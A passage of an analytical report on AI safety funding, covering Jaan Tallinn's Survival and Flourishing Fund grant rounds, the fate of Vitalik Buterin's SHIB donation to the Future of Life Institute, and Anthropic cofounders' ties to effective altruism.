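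Three of the nine have therefore led an organisation that Tallinn founded or financed, and Mowshowitz is well known among rationalists. These ties connect them to the people Tallinn already knew when he started giving, not to Coefficient Giving. The Fairness Track's members had the weakest ties to that circle, so they were the most likely to provide outside judgement if Tallinn wanted it.

| Evaluators | People | Planned | Recommended | Average per person |
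|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $6–12 million | $14.97 million | $2.5 million |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $13.99 million | $4.7 million |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $1.80 million | $0.6 million |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | simulated | none stated | $3.58 million | |

The Fairness Track's members placed about 5% of the money, or about an eighth as much per person as the Freedom Track's members. Their track fell short of the bottom of its range, while the other two went over budget. Tallinn may have put less weight on their opinions. They may also have found few applications worth much money, so that their curves reached zero early, or his final adjustments may have gone against them. In any of these cases, the panel least connected to his circle would have had the least effect on the round.

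Three Recommenders stayed anonymous, which makes influence harder to trace. Two were on the Main Track and one was on the Freedom Track, where three people directed almost $14 million. The published table doesn't show whether a Freedom Track grant reflects the judgement of Mowshowitz, Watson or the anonymous third member.

### Did the special tracks widen the field?

The Freedom Track's largest recommendation was $1.561 million to MIRI, followed by $1.002 million to PIBBSS, which supports AI safety research by people from other disciplines. Together they made up 18% of the track's money. Tallinn had also funded MIRI before.

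Applicants could flag themselves for either special track, both or neither. Applications flagged for the Freedom Track received $11.82 million from all Recommenders combined, while the track's own members recommended $13.99 million. So at least $2.17 million of the members' recommendations went to groups that had not flagged themselves for the track, and the real figure is probably higher. The organisers acknowledge that Recommenders crossed the boundaries so often that the distinction between tracks lost much of its meaning.

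Applications with a fairness flag received $14.31 million, or 42% of the round, which defenders of the tracks could cite as a good result. But a flag records how a group describes itself on a form, and most of the money went to applicants who had flagged both tracks. Those that flagged fairness alone received $3.6 million.

A better test is to look for grantees that nobody else would have funded. Three groups received recommendations from the Fairness Track only: the AI & Democracy Foundation ($195,000), Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell University ($170,000) and a collaboration with a cybersecurity centre at Berkeley ($141,000). These total $506,000, or 1.5% of the round, so the track widened the range of grantees, but only slightly. Its largest recommendation, $318,000, went to the Centre for the Governance of AI, which is well established in the field. In 2023 that centre received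 its grants through Effective Ventures, the charity that also received money for the Centre for Effective Altruism at the time.

### The ten largest grantees

The ten largest recommendations of 2025 come to just under $13 million, or 38% of the total. Almost half of the remaining money went to groups that received less than $400,000 each. Groups will receive much of the money in the table below only if they first raise money elsewhere, under a matching scheme the fund introduced that year.

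| Grantee | Recommended | Of which conditional on matching | Largest part came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $2,035,000 | $500,000 | Main Track |
| AI Policy Institute | $1,635,000 | none | Main Track |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $1,607,000 | $1,392,000 | Freedom Track |
| SecureDNA | $1,500,000 | none | Main Track |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,311,000 | $500,000 | Main Track |
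| Palisade Research | $1,133,000 | $928,000 | Main Track |
| RAND, Technology and Security Policy Center | $1,022,000 | $22,000 | Freedom Track |
| PIBBSS | $1,014,000 | $994,000 | Freedom Track |
| FAR AI | $919,000 | $719,000 | Synthetic Mean |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $783,000 | $200,000 | Synthetic Mean |

The recipients on the list do several kinds of work. The AI Futures Project wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, and the AI Policy Institute polls the American public about AI. SecureDNA screens orders for synthetic DNA to stop people buying the ingredients of a dangerous pathogen. RAND is a large, long-established policy research organisation that does not owe its existence to effective altruism or the rationalists.

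Two of the ten, MIRI and Lightcone, are central rationalist institutions. Lightcone's team runs LessWrong and the Lighthaven meeting place. The two institutions' share of the round is larger than the table shows, because Lightcone also receives grants on behalf of smaller projects that have no charity of their own. Including four such grants, $2.51 million passed through Lightcone. Adding MIRI's grant and its half of a grant to another research programme brings the total to about $4.4 million, or 13% of the round. Lightcone's staff don't direct those projects, but the researchers behind them are close enough to Lightcone to use it as their host.

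Bodies that carry the EA name received very little by comparison. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's conferences and online forum, got $117,000, or about a third of 1% of the total, all of it from the Main Track. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has analysed the EA movement's surveys, received about $1.1 million for its own teams and two projects it hosted. Support for EA bodies was more visible in the second half of 2023, when three teams at the Centre for Effective Altruism were listed for $405,000 between them and the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker run by effective altruists, for about $760,000. By funding the Long-Term Future Fund, Tallinn was letting EA grantmakers choose the final recipients.

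Some of the grants went well outside both communities. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank in Washington, was the eleventh-largest recipient in 2025. It received $777,000 from the Main and Freedom Tracks, up from $518,000 in 2024 and $189,000 in the second round of 2023. Tallinn's money therefore went to the kind of organisation for which Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, was seeking other donors. Its staff had named conservative policy groups as promising grantees that might not suit Good Ventures.

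### How much overlap with Coefficient Giving would be surprising?

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded several of the top ten grantees in earlier years, including MIRI and RAND. This overlap is poor evidence of copying, because Coefficient makes so many grants that a funder choosing independently would share most of its grantees with Coefficient by chance.

Coefficient made 226 AI safety grants in 2025, according to the funder bulletin cited earlier. If each went to a different group and the field contains 400 groups worth funding, Coefficient supports 56.5% of the field. Someone who picked ten groups at random would then share an average of 5.7 with Coefficient. They would share eight or more about 11% of the time, and nine or ten just under 3% of the time, so chance would be an unlikely explanation only for nine or ten shared grantees.

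The baseline depends a good deal on the assumptions. Many of Coefficient's grants must be repeat grants to the same organisations. If the 226 grants went to 150 different groups, the expected number of shared grantees falls to 3.75, and seven would already be unusual. The size of the field is also a guess, and the smaller the field, the higher the expected overlap.

Measuring the overlap by dollars gives large grantees more weight. The AI Futures Project accounts for 16% of the money in the top ten, so whether Coefficient funds it affects the result as much as two grantees at the bottom of the list combined. Past grants can also mislead. When Open Philanthropy once supported a group but Good Ventures later stopped, counting the old grant suggests an agreement with the Survival and Flourishing Fund that no longer exists.

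How the money reached the ten is better evidence of whether the fund copies Coefficient than a count would be. Eight of them got the largest part of their recommendation from a particular track, where one enthusiastic Recommender may have been enough. Tallinn would have little need for twelve evaluators with their own budgets if he were simply following Coefficient's shortlist. But the Recommenders know the field from the inside, so they can share Coefficient's blind spots and make similar choices without either side consulting the other.

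### Nine minutes per application

How much the Recommenders rely on people and groups they already know depends partly on how much time they have. The fund expects each of them to spend about 30 hours on a round. According to Mowshowitz, more than 200 applications remained after the preliminary filter in 2026. Thirty hours spread over 200 applications is nine minutes each, before any meetings. He usually spends far more than 30 hours, sometimes several times as many, and still felt short of time.

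In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) warned readers that he had been unable to seriously investigate all the promising applications and had relied heavily on heuristics. In 2026 he described the process as "clearly breaking down" under the number of applications. Recommenders had to look at every application that had cleared the filter, often several times, in small pieces. Better software and AI tools had begun to help.

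Mowshowitz says he had already evaluated many of the applicants before the 2026 round. With nine minutes for each, that prior knowledge must matter a lot. A Recommender can form a fair opinion of a group whose work she has followed for years, but she has only the application form to judge an unknown group at a university she has never dealt with. Nothing in Mowshowitz's accounts suggests that he favoured his friends, but a rushed process favours familiar applicants even when every Recommender is trying to be fair.

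The same people also both work on grantmaking and receive grants. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, has worked on grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, and Lightcone is one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's largest grantees. In 2026 he launched Lightcone Commons, a platform that applies the S-Process to other donors' money, with Mowshowitz among its first evaluators. Even if nobody has behaved badly, this matters because a small set of people decide on grants, apply for them and design the procedures, and an outsider has to persuade some of them to get in.

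The sharpest conflict of interest in the 2025 round involved MIRI, whose two leaders, Bourgon and Soares, were among the six Main Track Recommenders while it was applying for money. Of the $1.607 million recommended to MIRI, $46,000 (3%) came from the Main Track and the rest came from the Freedom Track, where neither man was a Recommender. This is what one would expect if they had recused themselves from decisions about MIRI. If so, MIRI may even have received less money, since it would have lost its two most likely supporters on the larger panel.

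Recommenders who stand aside from the vote still have some influence. They discuss applications across the tracks, and the rules let them talk to each other and to Tallinn as much as they like outside the process. The two leaders of MIRI also helped to distribute $15 million among other organisations, some of which compete with MIRI for staff and donors, while others share its outlook. Tallinn and the organisers chose to invite them, which shows that he wanted to hear their view of the field.

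Despite his trust, MIRI received only $54,000 in 2024, about a thirtieth of what was recommended for it in 2025. The recommenders, the budget and the applicants' needs change from round to round. This makes the fund less predictable for grantees than a foundation with permanent programme officers. It also means that a group rejected one year will face different judges the next.

### Matching pledges

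Since 2025 the fund has offered part of its money as matching pledges, which a group can collect only if it raises money from others. The organisers want to diversify funding sources, encourage other donors to give more and make grantees less dependent on the fund. Applicants choose the rate, from $0.25 to $4 of Tallinn's money for every outside dollar. Accepting a match boosts an applicant in the algorithm, which counts some of the value of the outside money the pledge is expected to attract.

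FAR AI, which does technical safety research, chose the lowest matching rate for a pledge of $719,000. To collect all of it, FAR AI has to raise $2.876 million from others, so Tallinn would supply 20% of the combined sum. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose a rate of three to one. It needs only $90,000 from other donors to receive $270,000 from Tallinn, who would then supply 75%. FAR AI's arrangement does far more to reduce dependence on him.

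The published list has 29 groups with conditional pledges totaling $8.83 million. To collect all of it, they would have to raise about $15.4 million elsewhere. Another $0.88 million of conditional money began as Speculation Grants, so 28% of the round is conditional. Tallinn keeps that part if the outside money does not arrive, so the headline figure of $34.33 million is the most that will be paid out under the recommendations.

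Some donors who give under a match would have given anyway, and the pledge changes only when they give or which group they choose. It also matters a lot who the donors are. A hundred small donors make a group safer if Tallinn loses interest, but if the outside money comes from Coefficient Giving, the group's budget still depends on funders with a narrow range of opinion. Matching does at least test whether anyone else is prepared to fund a group, a question Lewars thinks every grantee should face.

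### Climate, animals and human enhancement

For 2026 the organisers planned to distribute $20–40 million. Alongside the main round, they announced three theme rounds that went beyond AI, on climate change, animal welfare, and what they call human self-enhancement and empowerment. Each had a budget of $2–4 million, so together they made up 30% of the plan. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says it aims to diversify the types of organisation it supports and move into causes that earlier rounds may have neglected.

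Unlike the 2025 tracks, each of these rounds has its own Recommenders, chosen for their knowledge of the subject, and only they review its applications. Climate applicants therefore don't compete with MIRI for the Recommenders' attention. The fund accepts climate projects unrelated to AI, such as carbon capture and ecosystem restoration, and the other two themes aren't limited to AI either.

Every theme applicant still needs a Speculation Grant to be guaranteed consideration, though, and the themes have no Speculators of their own. The Speculators, whom Tallinn or an adviser chose largely to judge work on existential risk, therefore decide which climate and animal charities the specialists see. They can also move an application to another round if they think it has a better chance there. Tallinn is the only funder in all three.

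Some of the themes are further than others from the interests of Tallinn's circle. Animal welfare is one of effective altruism's oldest causes, and Coefficient Giving already spends heavily on it. The announcement on human enhancement presents greater human intelligence as a way for people to keep pace with AI, which is close to his existing concerns. Climate change is the furthest from those interests, since neither the rationalists nor EA's main AI funders have made it a priority.

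The organisers scheduled the main round's results for September 2026, the theme results for the end of November, and payments into March 2027. The budgets are a weak guide to how much the specialists will allocate. In 2025 the Freedom and Fairness Tracks had identical budgets, but one allocated nearly eight times as much as the other.

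## Was Vitalik Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute effective altruist money?

Tallinn invites evaluators for each round and can adjust the result. Vitalik Buterin has no comparable control over the money he gave the Future of Life Institute in 2021. He made one unconditional gift, and the institute's directors have decided how to spend it since. Whether it was EA money therefore depends on both why Buterin gave it and who controls it now.

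### Half the supply of a joke currency

In early 2021, the makers of several new dog-themed cryptocurrencies sent Buterin huge quantities of their tokens without his asking. The largest batch was about 500 trillion Shiba Inu (SHIB) tokens, half of all in existence. Shiba Inu is a meme coin, a cryptocurrency based on a joke, whose price depends on how much attention it gets. According to U.Today's *Vitalik Buterin Unveils What He Did With 500 Trillion SHIB*, Buterin believes the creators wanted to advertise that he owned half the supply so that their coin would become the next Dogecoin, an earlier dog-themed coin. The price rose quickly, and his tokens were soon worth more than $1 billion on paper.

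Buterin thought the bubble would burst, so he hurried to exchange some of the tokens for ether and gave the proceeds away, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*. In May 2021 he sent GiveWell 13,292 ether, then worth about $54 million. He also gave MIRI 1,050 ether, worth about $4.3 million at the same price, and gave 500 ether, or about $2 million, to the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own laws.

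Buterin divided a much larger gift of unsold SHIB equally between CryptoRelief, which raised money for medical relief in India during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the Future of Life Institute. He also "burned" about 410 trillion tokens by sending them to an address from which nobody can retrieve them. If he had sold little of his SHIB by then, the two charities shared about 90 trillion tokens, or 45 trillion each. The burned tokens were worth billions of dollars at the market price, though no one could have sold that many without crashing the price.

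### How much money did the institute receive?

Most references, including InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, give the figure as $665.8 million, the market value of the institute's SHIB tokens at the time of the gift. But a market price only shows what someone recently paid for a small amount, and a seller with a large holding can't get more than the interested buyers have to spend. Buterin knew that few people were trading SHIB in large amounts, and he expected the institute to get only $10–25 million from selling the tokens, less than 4% of their market value.

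In March 2026 Buterin wrote that the actual sum was around $500 million. In reporting on his post, CryptoPotato attributed that sum to the institute alone, while MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Explains $500M SHIB Gift, Pushes Back on AI Regulation Campaigns* attributed it to the institute and CryptoRelief together.

The institute's tax returns, which the news organisation ProPublica publishes, support the first reading. According to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, it reported contributions of $670.5 million for 2021 and a loss of $123.6 million on the sale of assets. If the whole loss came from selling Buterin's tokens, the institute realised

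$665.8 million − $123.6 million = $542.2 million

The institute's net assets rose from $2.4 million to $537.1 million over the year, not counting anything that CryptoRelief received. The exact proceeds are less certain, because some of the loss may have come from other assets and the institute may not have sold every token by December.

The gift was enormous for the institute, which had received $13.5 million in contributions from 2014 to 2020. In 2020 it spent $469,000 and reported no salaries. In July 2021 it announced a $25 million grant programme with Buterin's money. He had expected the whole gift to bring in no more than that.

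Buterin had therefore decided to give away tokens he thought would bring in $10–25 million. Nobody inside or outside EA had considered whether the institute should receive half a billion dollars. A foundation planning a grant of that size would normally study the recipient for months and pay in instalments, and might well attach conditions.

### Did effective altruists persuade him?

Some effective altruists have claimed part of the credit for Buterin's donations. The best evidence is *Vitalik Buterin just donated $54M in ETH to GiveWell*, an EA Forum discussion from the week of the gifts. A commenter there said that several people in investing groups connected to LessWrong and EA had written to Buterin directly and asked people closer to him to raise the idea of donating. He donated less than two days after they started discussing it on Facebook. The commenter was unsure how much influence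 they had, and another participant was equally cautious about claiming credit.

The timing suggests some influence but doesn't prove it. By his own account, Buterin was rushing to sell before a bubble burst, and he could have donated that week without hearing from anyone. He may not have needed effective altruists to tell him about GiveWell or MIRI either, since he had previously been active on LessWrong, according to the same discussion. CryptoRelief, which received half of the donated SHIB, was not an effective altruist project.

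The claim is even weaker for the Future of Life Institute. Lists of his donations from that week include GiveWell, MIRI, the Charter Cities Institute and CryptoRelief, but not the institute. According to Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?*, Buterin recalled that the institute itself had pitched him a roadmap for reducing the major existential risks, including those from AI, biology and nuclear weapons, along with work to promote peace and help people find out what is true. The effective altruists' messages may have encouraged him to donate his tokens, but there is almost no evidence that they steered him to the institute.

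### Where Buterin stands

Buterin's own gifts show sympathy for EA. He gave GiveWell $54 million, so he presumably trusts its way of choosing charities. His gift to MIRI, a much less conventional choice, ties him to the rationalists. He also discussed the 2021 donations on the 80,000 Hours podcast. But GiveWell and MIRI together received about $58 million, while the Future of Life Institute realised roughly nine times as much from his gift.

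Ideas have passed in the other direction as well. The EA Forum has hosted discussions of Buterin's proposals for funding public goods since about 2019, including a question about whether any EA organisation was using his mechanism for matching donations. This mechanism, quadratic funding, adds up the square roots of everybody's gifts to a project and squares the result to determine the project's total:

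total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

If one person gives $100, the project gets $100 with no match. If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots of their donations add up to 100, and the formula squares that sum to produce $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from the matching fund. In practice, the fund scales these amounts down to what it can afford.

Quadratic funding sends money where many people want it, and a single rich donor has little effect on the match. EA grantmaking relies much more on specialists to compare the options. Buterin has supported both approaches, so his GiveWell gift doesn't show that he wants EA's experts to direct his money. The source of his wealth doesn't show this either, since it came from Ethereum rather than a company that EA donors financed.

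### The institute's founders and early donors

Five people founded the institute in 2014: Tallinn, the MIT cosmologist Max Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark, then a postdoctoral researcher at Tufts University. They were closer to the rationalists than to organised EA. In 2015, the Center for Applied Rationality included the institute in a set of case studies on the center's own effect on existential risk. The institute's tax return for 2024 lists the same five people as its board, so the gift did not bring in new directors.

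Elon Musk was the institute's most important early donor. He gave $10 million for AI safety research in 2015, and $7 million of grants went to 37 projects in the first round. An EA Forum article lists $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy and about $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If all of Open Philanthropy's money arrived before 2021, it made up about 14% of the institute's contributions up to then. InfluenceWatch also names the EA group Founders Pledge as a donor. EA money helped the institute in its early years, but Musk gave about five times as much as Open Philanthropy.

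The institute's leaders have treated the EA community as one they should answer to. In January 2023, the Swedish magazine Expo reported that the institute had offered $100,000 to a foundation connected with Nya Dagbladet, a far-right online newspaper. Tegmark posted the institute's official statement on the EA Forum and replied to commenters there. He said the institute had withdrawn the offer after learning of the newspaper's positions during its checks on the grantee. This is good evidence of a social tie, though it doesn't show that EA funders influence the institute's decisions.

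The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* states that Buterin has no formal or informal role in the institute's decisions. The institute takes no money from governments or from AI companies, such as Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI. Tallinn has donated to the institute and is one of its five directors, subject to the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others. An earlier version of the page described him as the one exception to a rule that donors do not influence the institute's positions. Tallinn therefore has more say than Buterin over how the institute spends Buterin's gift.

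### What happened to the half-billion dollars?

The Future of Life Institute reported net assets of $537.1 million, but a year later, at the end of 2022, it had $11.6 million. The table below uses figures from its *2023 financial statement*, which also covers 2022.

| | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Net assets at the end of 2021 | 537.1 |
| Donations, dividends and interest | +4.4 |
| Losses on investments | −150.8 |
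| Grants to charitable organisations | −372.7 |
| The institute's own programmes and administration | −6.3 |
| Net assets at the end of 2022 | 11.6 |

Investment losses took more than a quarter of the fund in one year. Most of the rest went out as grants, but the institute's leaders kept control of a large part of this money. The biggest grant on record is $162.6 million to set up the Lightcone Foundation, a separate charity in Nevada that Tegmark leads. (It is unrelated to Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong.) Another $25.0 million set up the Future of Life Foundation, which helps start new organisations. Aguirre is its president and Chita-Tegmark its treasurer, according to Cause IQ's *Future of Life Foundation*.

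Kindora, a commercial database of grants, lists both amounts in *Future of Life Institute*. It dates the grants to 2025, but that must be wrong, because the Future of Life Foundation reported receiving exactly $25,025,000 in 2022, and Lucido's *Lightcone Foundation* gives the Lightcone Foundation's 2022 revenue as $163.3 million. The Lightcone Foundation's stated purpose is to support the Future of Life Foundation's mission, mainly by making grants.

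These two grants account for half of the $372.7 million. Kindora's list includes about $33 million in other grants, some from later years. Even if the institute had made all of them in 2022, at least $152 million of that year's grants would have no named recipient. That money may have gone to another related charity or to a donor-advised fund, but the list is too incomplete to tell.

Donor-advised funds probably received some of the gift. The institute and the Lightcone Foundation have together given about $33 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a large sponsor of such funds. Some of these grants are described only in general terms, such as charitable work in support of the institute's mission. One would expect this if the institute planned to recommend final recipients later. The description of one $2.5 million grant, however, lists the AI policy group Encode, the Tarbell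 Center, the Elders, the Collective Intelligence Project and university research on nuclear war.

This arrangement makes the institute's grantees hard to count. If an advocacy group receives money from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, the group's donor list may not mention the institute. A comparison with Coefficient Giving's published grants would then understate how many recipients the two funders share.

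### Living off one gift

The institute now depends almost entirely on the Lightcone Foundation. In 2025 the foundation gave it $45.2 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements*. All other contributions that year came to less than $37,000. In 2024 the institute reported contributions of $21.14 million. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* lists a corresponding grant of $21.05 million, though under the wrong year. That leaves about $87,000 from all other donors.

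The institute describes part of Buterin's gift as an endowment, but the Lightcone Foundation holds much of this money, and the institute has started spending it quickly. The institute's spending rose from $17.4 million in 2024 to $46.2 million in 2025. Kindora puts the Lightcone Foundation's assets at $174.4 million, probably as of the end of 2024. Grants covering the institute's spending at the 2025 rate would alone use up those assets in just under four years if the investments earned nothing.

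For now, the fund frees the institute from the deference to Coefficient that Jack Lewars worried about. Its leaders can start and pay for a campaign that every other AI safety funder dislikes. This clearly adds diversity, but it also removes a check, because a group that has to persuade several donors may learn from their objections before it does something harmful.

### Who gets the grants?

The institute granted $26.7 million to other charities in 2025, or 58% of its spending. Its audited accounts don't list the recipients, but the grants Kindora lists from earlier years give some idea of what it funds. Excluding the Lightcone and Future of Life foundations, these total about $26.3 million, almost half of which went to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

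Another third, $8.3 million, went to the Improve the News Foundation, Tegmark's project to help readers compare how different outlets cover a story. The Lightcone Foundation gave it another $8.0 million. The institute also funded research on the consequences of nuclear war and gave $1.1 million to start Wise Ancestors, a biodiversity conservation project whose board includes Aguirre. These choices seem to reflect the preferences of the institute's founders more than recommendations from EA advisers.

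A few grants went to organisations in or near EA. The institute gave $100,000 to Longview Philanthropy, $365,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative for work with an AI safety centre at the University of California, and $161,865 to Good Ventures for a machine learning fellowship programme. Together, the Longview and Good Ventures grants were only about 1% of the $26.3 million.

Kindora's list probably mixes several years and omits some grants, so these percentages are rough. Only a very large EA grant among the missing ones would change the overall conclusion, and the untraced $152 million is large enough to include one.

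### From research grants to mass campaigns

In its first years, the institute was known mainly for research grants and conferences where AI researchers discussed safety. It now puts much more effort into reaching the public. After its 2023 pause letter, it published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

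The Pro-Human AI Declaration followed in March 2026. The institute organised it with people who rarely sign anything together. Its endorsers included the former US national security adviser Susan Rice, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. Supporting organisations included the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The declaration calls for mandatory tests of consumer products, criminal liability for executives responsible for catastrophic harm, and a halt to superintelligence until developers can prove it safe. More than a million people had signed it by September 2026.

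The institute also works directly on legislation. It argued successfully for the European Union's AI Act to cover general-purpose AI systems, and gave the think tank The Future Society $120,000 for advocacy on the act. It is listed in the EU's Transparency Register and files its accounts with the German parliament's lobby register. In 2025 it spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications, roughly three times as much as the year before, and $4.4 million on legal and professional services. The accounts don't separate lobbying from other work, so the total spent on lobbying is unknown.

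EA's main funders have also supported AI policy work, but this coalition of trade unionists, religious leaders and right-wing broadcasters is well outside EA's usual circles. The institute chose the coalition without needing those funders' permission.

### Buterin's objection

On 13 March 2026, Buterin responded on X to people who had linked him to the institute's policy campaigns because of his gift. He said he had donated to support a broad programme against existential risks, and that the institute had since moved towards cultural and political action. According to CryptoPotato, he worried that well-funded political campaigns could provoke a backlash and end in solutions that were "both authoritarian and fragile".

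Biosecurity was his main example. One way to prevent engineered pandemics is to make AI models and DNA-synthesis machines refuse dangerous requests. Buterin thinks people will find ways around these restrictions, for instance by retraining the models. Governments that rely on the restrictions may then try to close the gaps by banning open-source AI, and later by backing one trusted company and stopping everyone else from catching up. He thinks the rest of the world would treat this strategy as hostile. His criticism applies to Tallinn's fund as well as the institute, since the fund supports SecureDNA's screening of DNA orders.

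He also pointed out that rules on technology often exempt national security organisations, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s AI Strategy*. If government laboratories are among the most likely sources of a leaked pathogen, a law that exempts them does not address much of the danger.

Buterin prefers to make defence easier, an approach he calls d/acc, short for defensive acceleration. It means speeding up technologies that protect people without giving anyone more control over them. His recent funding decisions include about $40 million for secure hardware and systems that improve privacy and cybersecurity, slightly less than the institute spent in 2025.

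According to Buterin, the institute justifies the change by arguing that since 2021 very capable AI has come much closer and the large AI companies have built up big lobbying budgets that someone has to counter. Aguirre, the institute's executive director, had already made the argument about timing in October 2025, when the institute published its statement on superintelligence. He said that "time is running out" and that the technology might arrive within one or two years.

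If Aguirre is right about the timing, secure hardware may arrive too late to help, and a political campaign could be worth the risk of a backlash. Buterin's objection is stronger if progress is slower, or if governments enforce the rules selectively. The better cybersecurity he proposes would make it harder for an AI system to break into computers, but it wouldn't stop a company from building a system it can't control.

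Their disagreement is also narrower than the headlines suggested. Buterin praised the Pro-Human AI Declaration for uniting conservatives, progressives, libertarians and religious leaders behind keeping humans in charge. He welcomed the institute's research on preventing AI from concentrating power, and wished the institute well. Not all of the money has moved to politics, either. The institute and the Lightcone Foundation paid for work on news and nuclear war, which was part of the roadmap Buterin remembers.

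### What an unconditional gift gives up

Buterin could have kept more influence by restricting the gift to the roadmap in the pitch, giving the tokens in stages, or putting them in a donor-advised fund and recommending grants year by year. The institute describes his gift as unconditional, and by the end of 2025 none of its net assets carried donor restrictions. In accounting terms, the board and management may spend unrestricted funds on anything that serves the organisation's mission, even if it departs from the roadmap.

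Giving the tokens without conditions was reasonable for someone who expected them to raise $10–25 million. Lawyers and reporting requirements would have taken time while the price was falling, and the institute might have ended up with less. The risk became serious only because the sale raised much more than expected.

Buterin's sympathy for EA is therefore weak evidence of where this money goes now. Even if he had taken all his advice from EA grantmakers in 2021, the institute would still be free to ignore them, and its budget wouldn't change if he broke with EA tomorrow. A donor's network matters while the donor still chooses the grants, as Tallinn does at his fund, but the recipient's network matters more after an unconditional gift.

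At the institute, that network starts with its five founders. They have old ties to the rationalists and received some early money from EA funders, but their largest grants went to organisations that they or their colleagues run. Aguirre sits on the boards of seven related or allied nonprofits, including the Lightcone Foundation, which holds much of the remaining money. Tallinn is the clearest link between the institute and the other donors to AI safety. He helps govern the institute, which refuses Anthropic's money, but owns a large stake in Anthropic himself.

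## How closely are Anthropic's cofounders and early employees tied to effective altruism?

Anthropic's seven cofounders have promised 80% of their equity to charity. That share was worth $112 billion at the listing price, so together they hold about $140 billion, nine times Forbes's estimate of Tallinn's stake. The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei have kept their distance from effective altruism in public. Several of the seven nevertheless have ties to it through pledges, a marriage and past advisory work, while a few have no known tie.

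### The seven cofounders

Fortune (2026) lists the seven people in the table below. "None found" means that coverage of Anthropic's links to EA mentions no ties for that person. Journalists have written much more about the Amodeis than about Sam McCandlish or Chris Olah, so "None found" is weak evidence that someone has no ties.

| Cofounder | Documented ties to EA | Own statements |
|---|---|---|
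| Dario Amodei | Signed the Giving What We Can Pledge in 2010; wrote a guest post for GiveWell; advised Open Philanthropy; shared a house with Holden Karnofsky | Explained publicly how he had allocated a $10,000 donation; has not embraced the EA label |
| Daniela Amodei | Married to Karnofsky, who cofounded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy; donated to GiveWell in her twenties | Told Wired in 2025 that she does not identify with the term |
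| Tom Brown | Signed the Giving What We Can Pledge | None found |
| Jack Clark | Signed the Giving What We Can Pledge | None found |
| Jared Kaplan | None found | Recalled discussing with Dario Amodei which charitable causes could do the most good |
| Sam McCandlish | None found | None found |
| Chris Olah | None found, apart from interviews on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2021 | None found |

Dario Amodei's ties are the oldest. He joined Giving What We Can in 2010, while still a student, as its 43rd member. The group had started in Oxford in November 2009 with 23 members. About 11,500 people have now signed its pledge to donate 10% of their income, according to Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026), an Argentine article that draws on a Wall Street Journal analysis. Amodei joined before the movement had adopted the name "effective altruism".

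The Giving What We Can pledge that Amodei signed originally committed signers to fighting poverty in developing countries. The organization broadened it in 2014 to improving the lives of others, and neither version was about AI. Amodei also publicly explained his $10,000 donation to VillageReach, which works to improve access to vaccines. In those years he was a fairly typical early effective altruist, interested in evidence about global health.

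Amodei's later work brought him closer to Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety. The pseudonymous EA Forum user burner2 (2025), in *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, wrote that Amodei once shared a group house with Karnofsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. At the time, Amodei and Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. The advisory role matters more than the pledge for the independence of his judgement, because he helped Open Philanthropy understand the technology. They may well agree about AI partly because Open Philanthropy learned from him.

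Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has the closest personal tie to EA of the seven cofounders. Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, helped build EA's main grantmaker and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. The company had not announced the appointment, but a spokesperson confirmed it to Fortune (2025) after Karnofsky updated his LinkedIn profile. He later led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous AI capabilities.

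The family's interest in GiveWell probably came before Daniela Amodei married Karnofsky in 2017. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, she remembered her brother as a GiveWell fan in about 2007 or 2008, when GiveWell was new. A shared interest in GiveWell may have helped bring the Amodeis and Karnofsky together.

Brown runs Anthropic's computing infrastructure, and Clark directs the Anthropic Institute. Knowing when they signed would help in interpreting their pledges, because anyone who signed before 2014 promised money for poverty relief, while a later signer could have had AI safety in mind from the start.

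Kaplan's tie to effective altruism is the hardest to classify. At a Hertz Foundation event in April 2025, he told the story of his car ride with Dario Amodei and joked that the two students had "so much largesse" to distribute, according to KSL. Their conversation in the car may have drawn on GiveWell, given Amodei's early enthusiasm for it. The evidence shows only that Kaplan is close to Amodei and shared his interest in comparing charities.

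### Early employees

Ben Mann joined Anthropic at the start, and Transformer calls him a cofounder, although he is not one of the seven. In 2019, two years before Anthropic existed, he published a blog post titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". He therefore did not pick up the label from his colleagues there, but he may have changed his mind since.

Amanda Askell, who wrote the principles that guide the behaviour of Anthropic's Claude models, was the 67th person to sign the pledge. She also wrote a doctoral thesis on how ethics should deal with infinite quantities of value, a problem that interests many EA philosophers but few other people. She was once married to the philosopher William MacAskill, but that is poor evidence of what she believes now compared with her own choices.

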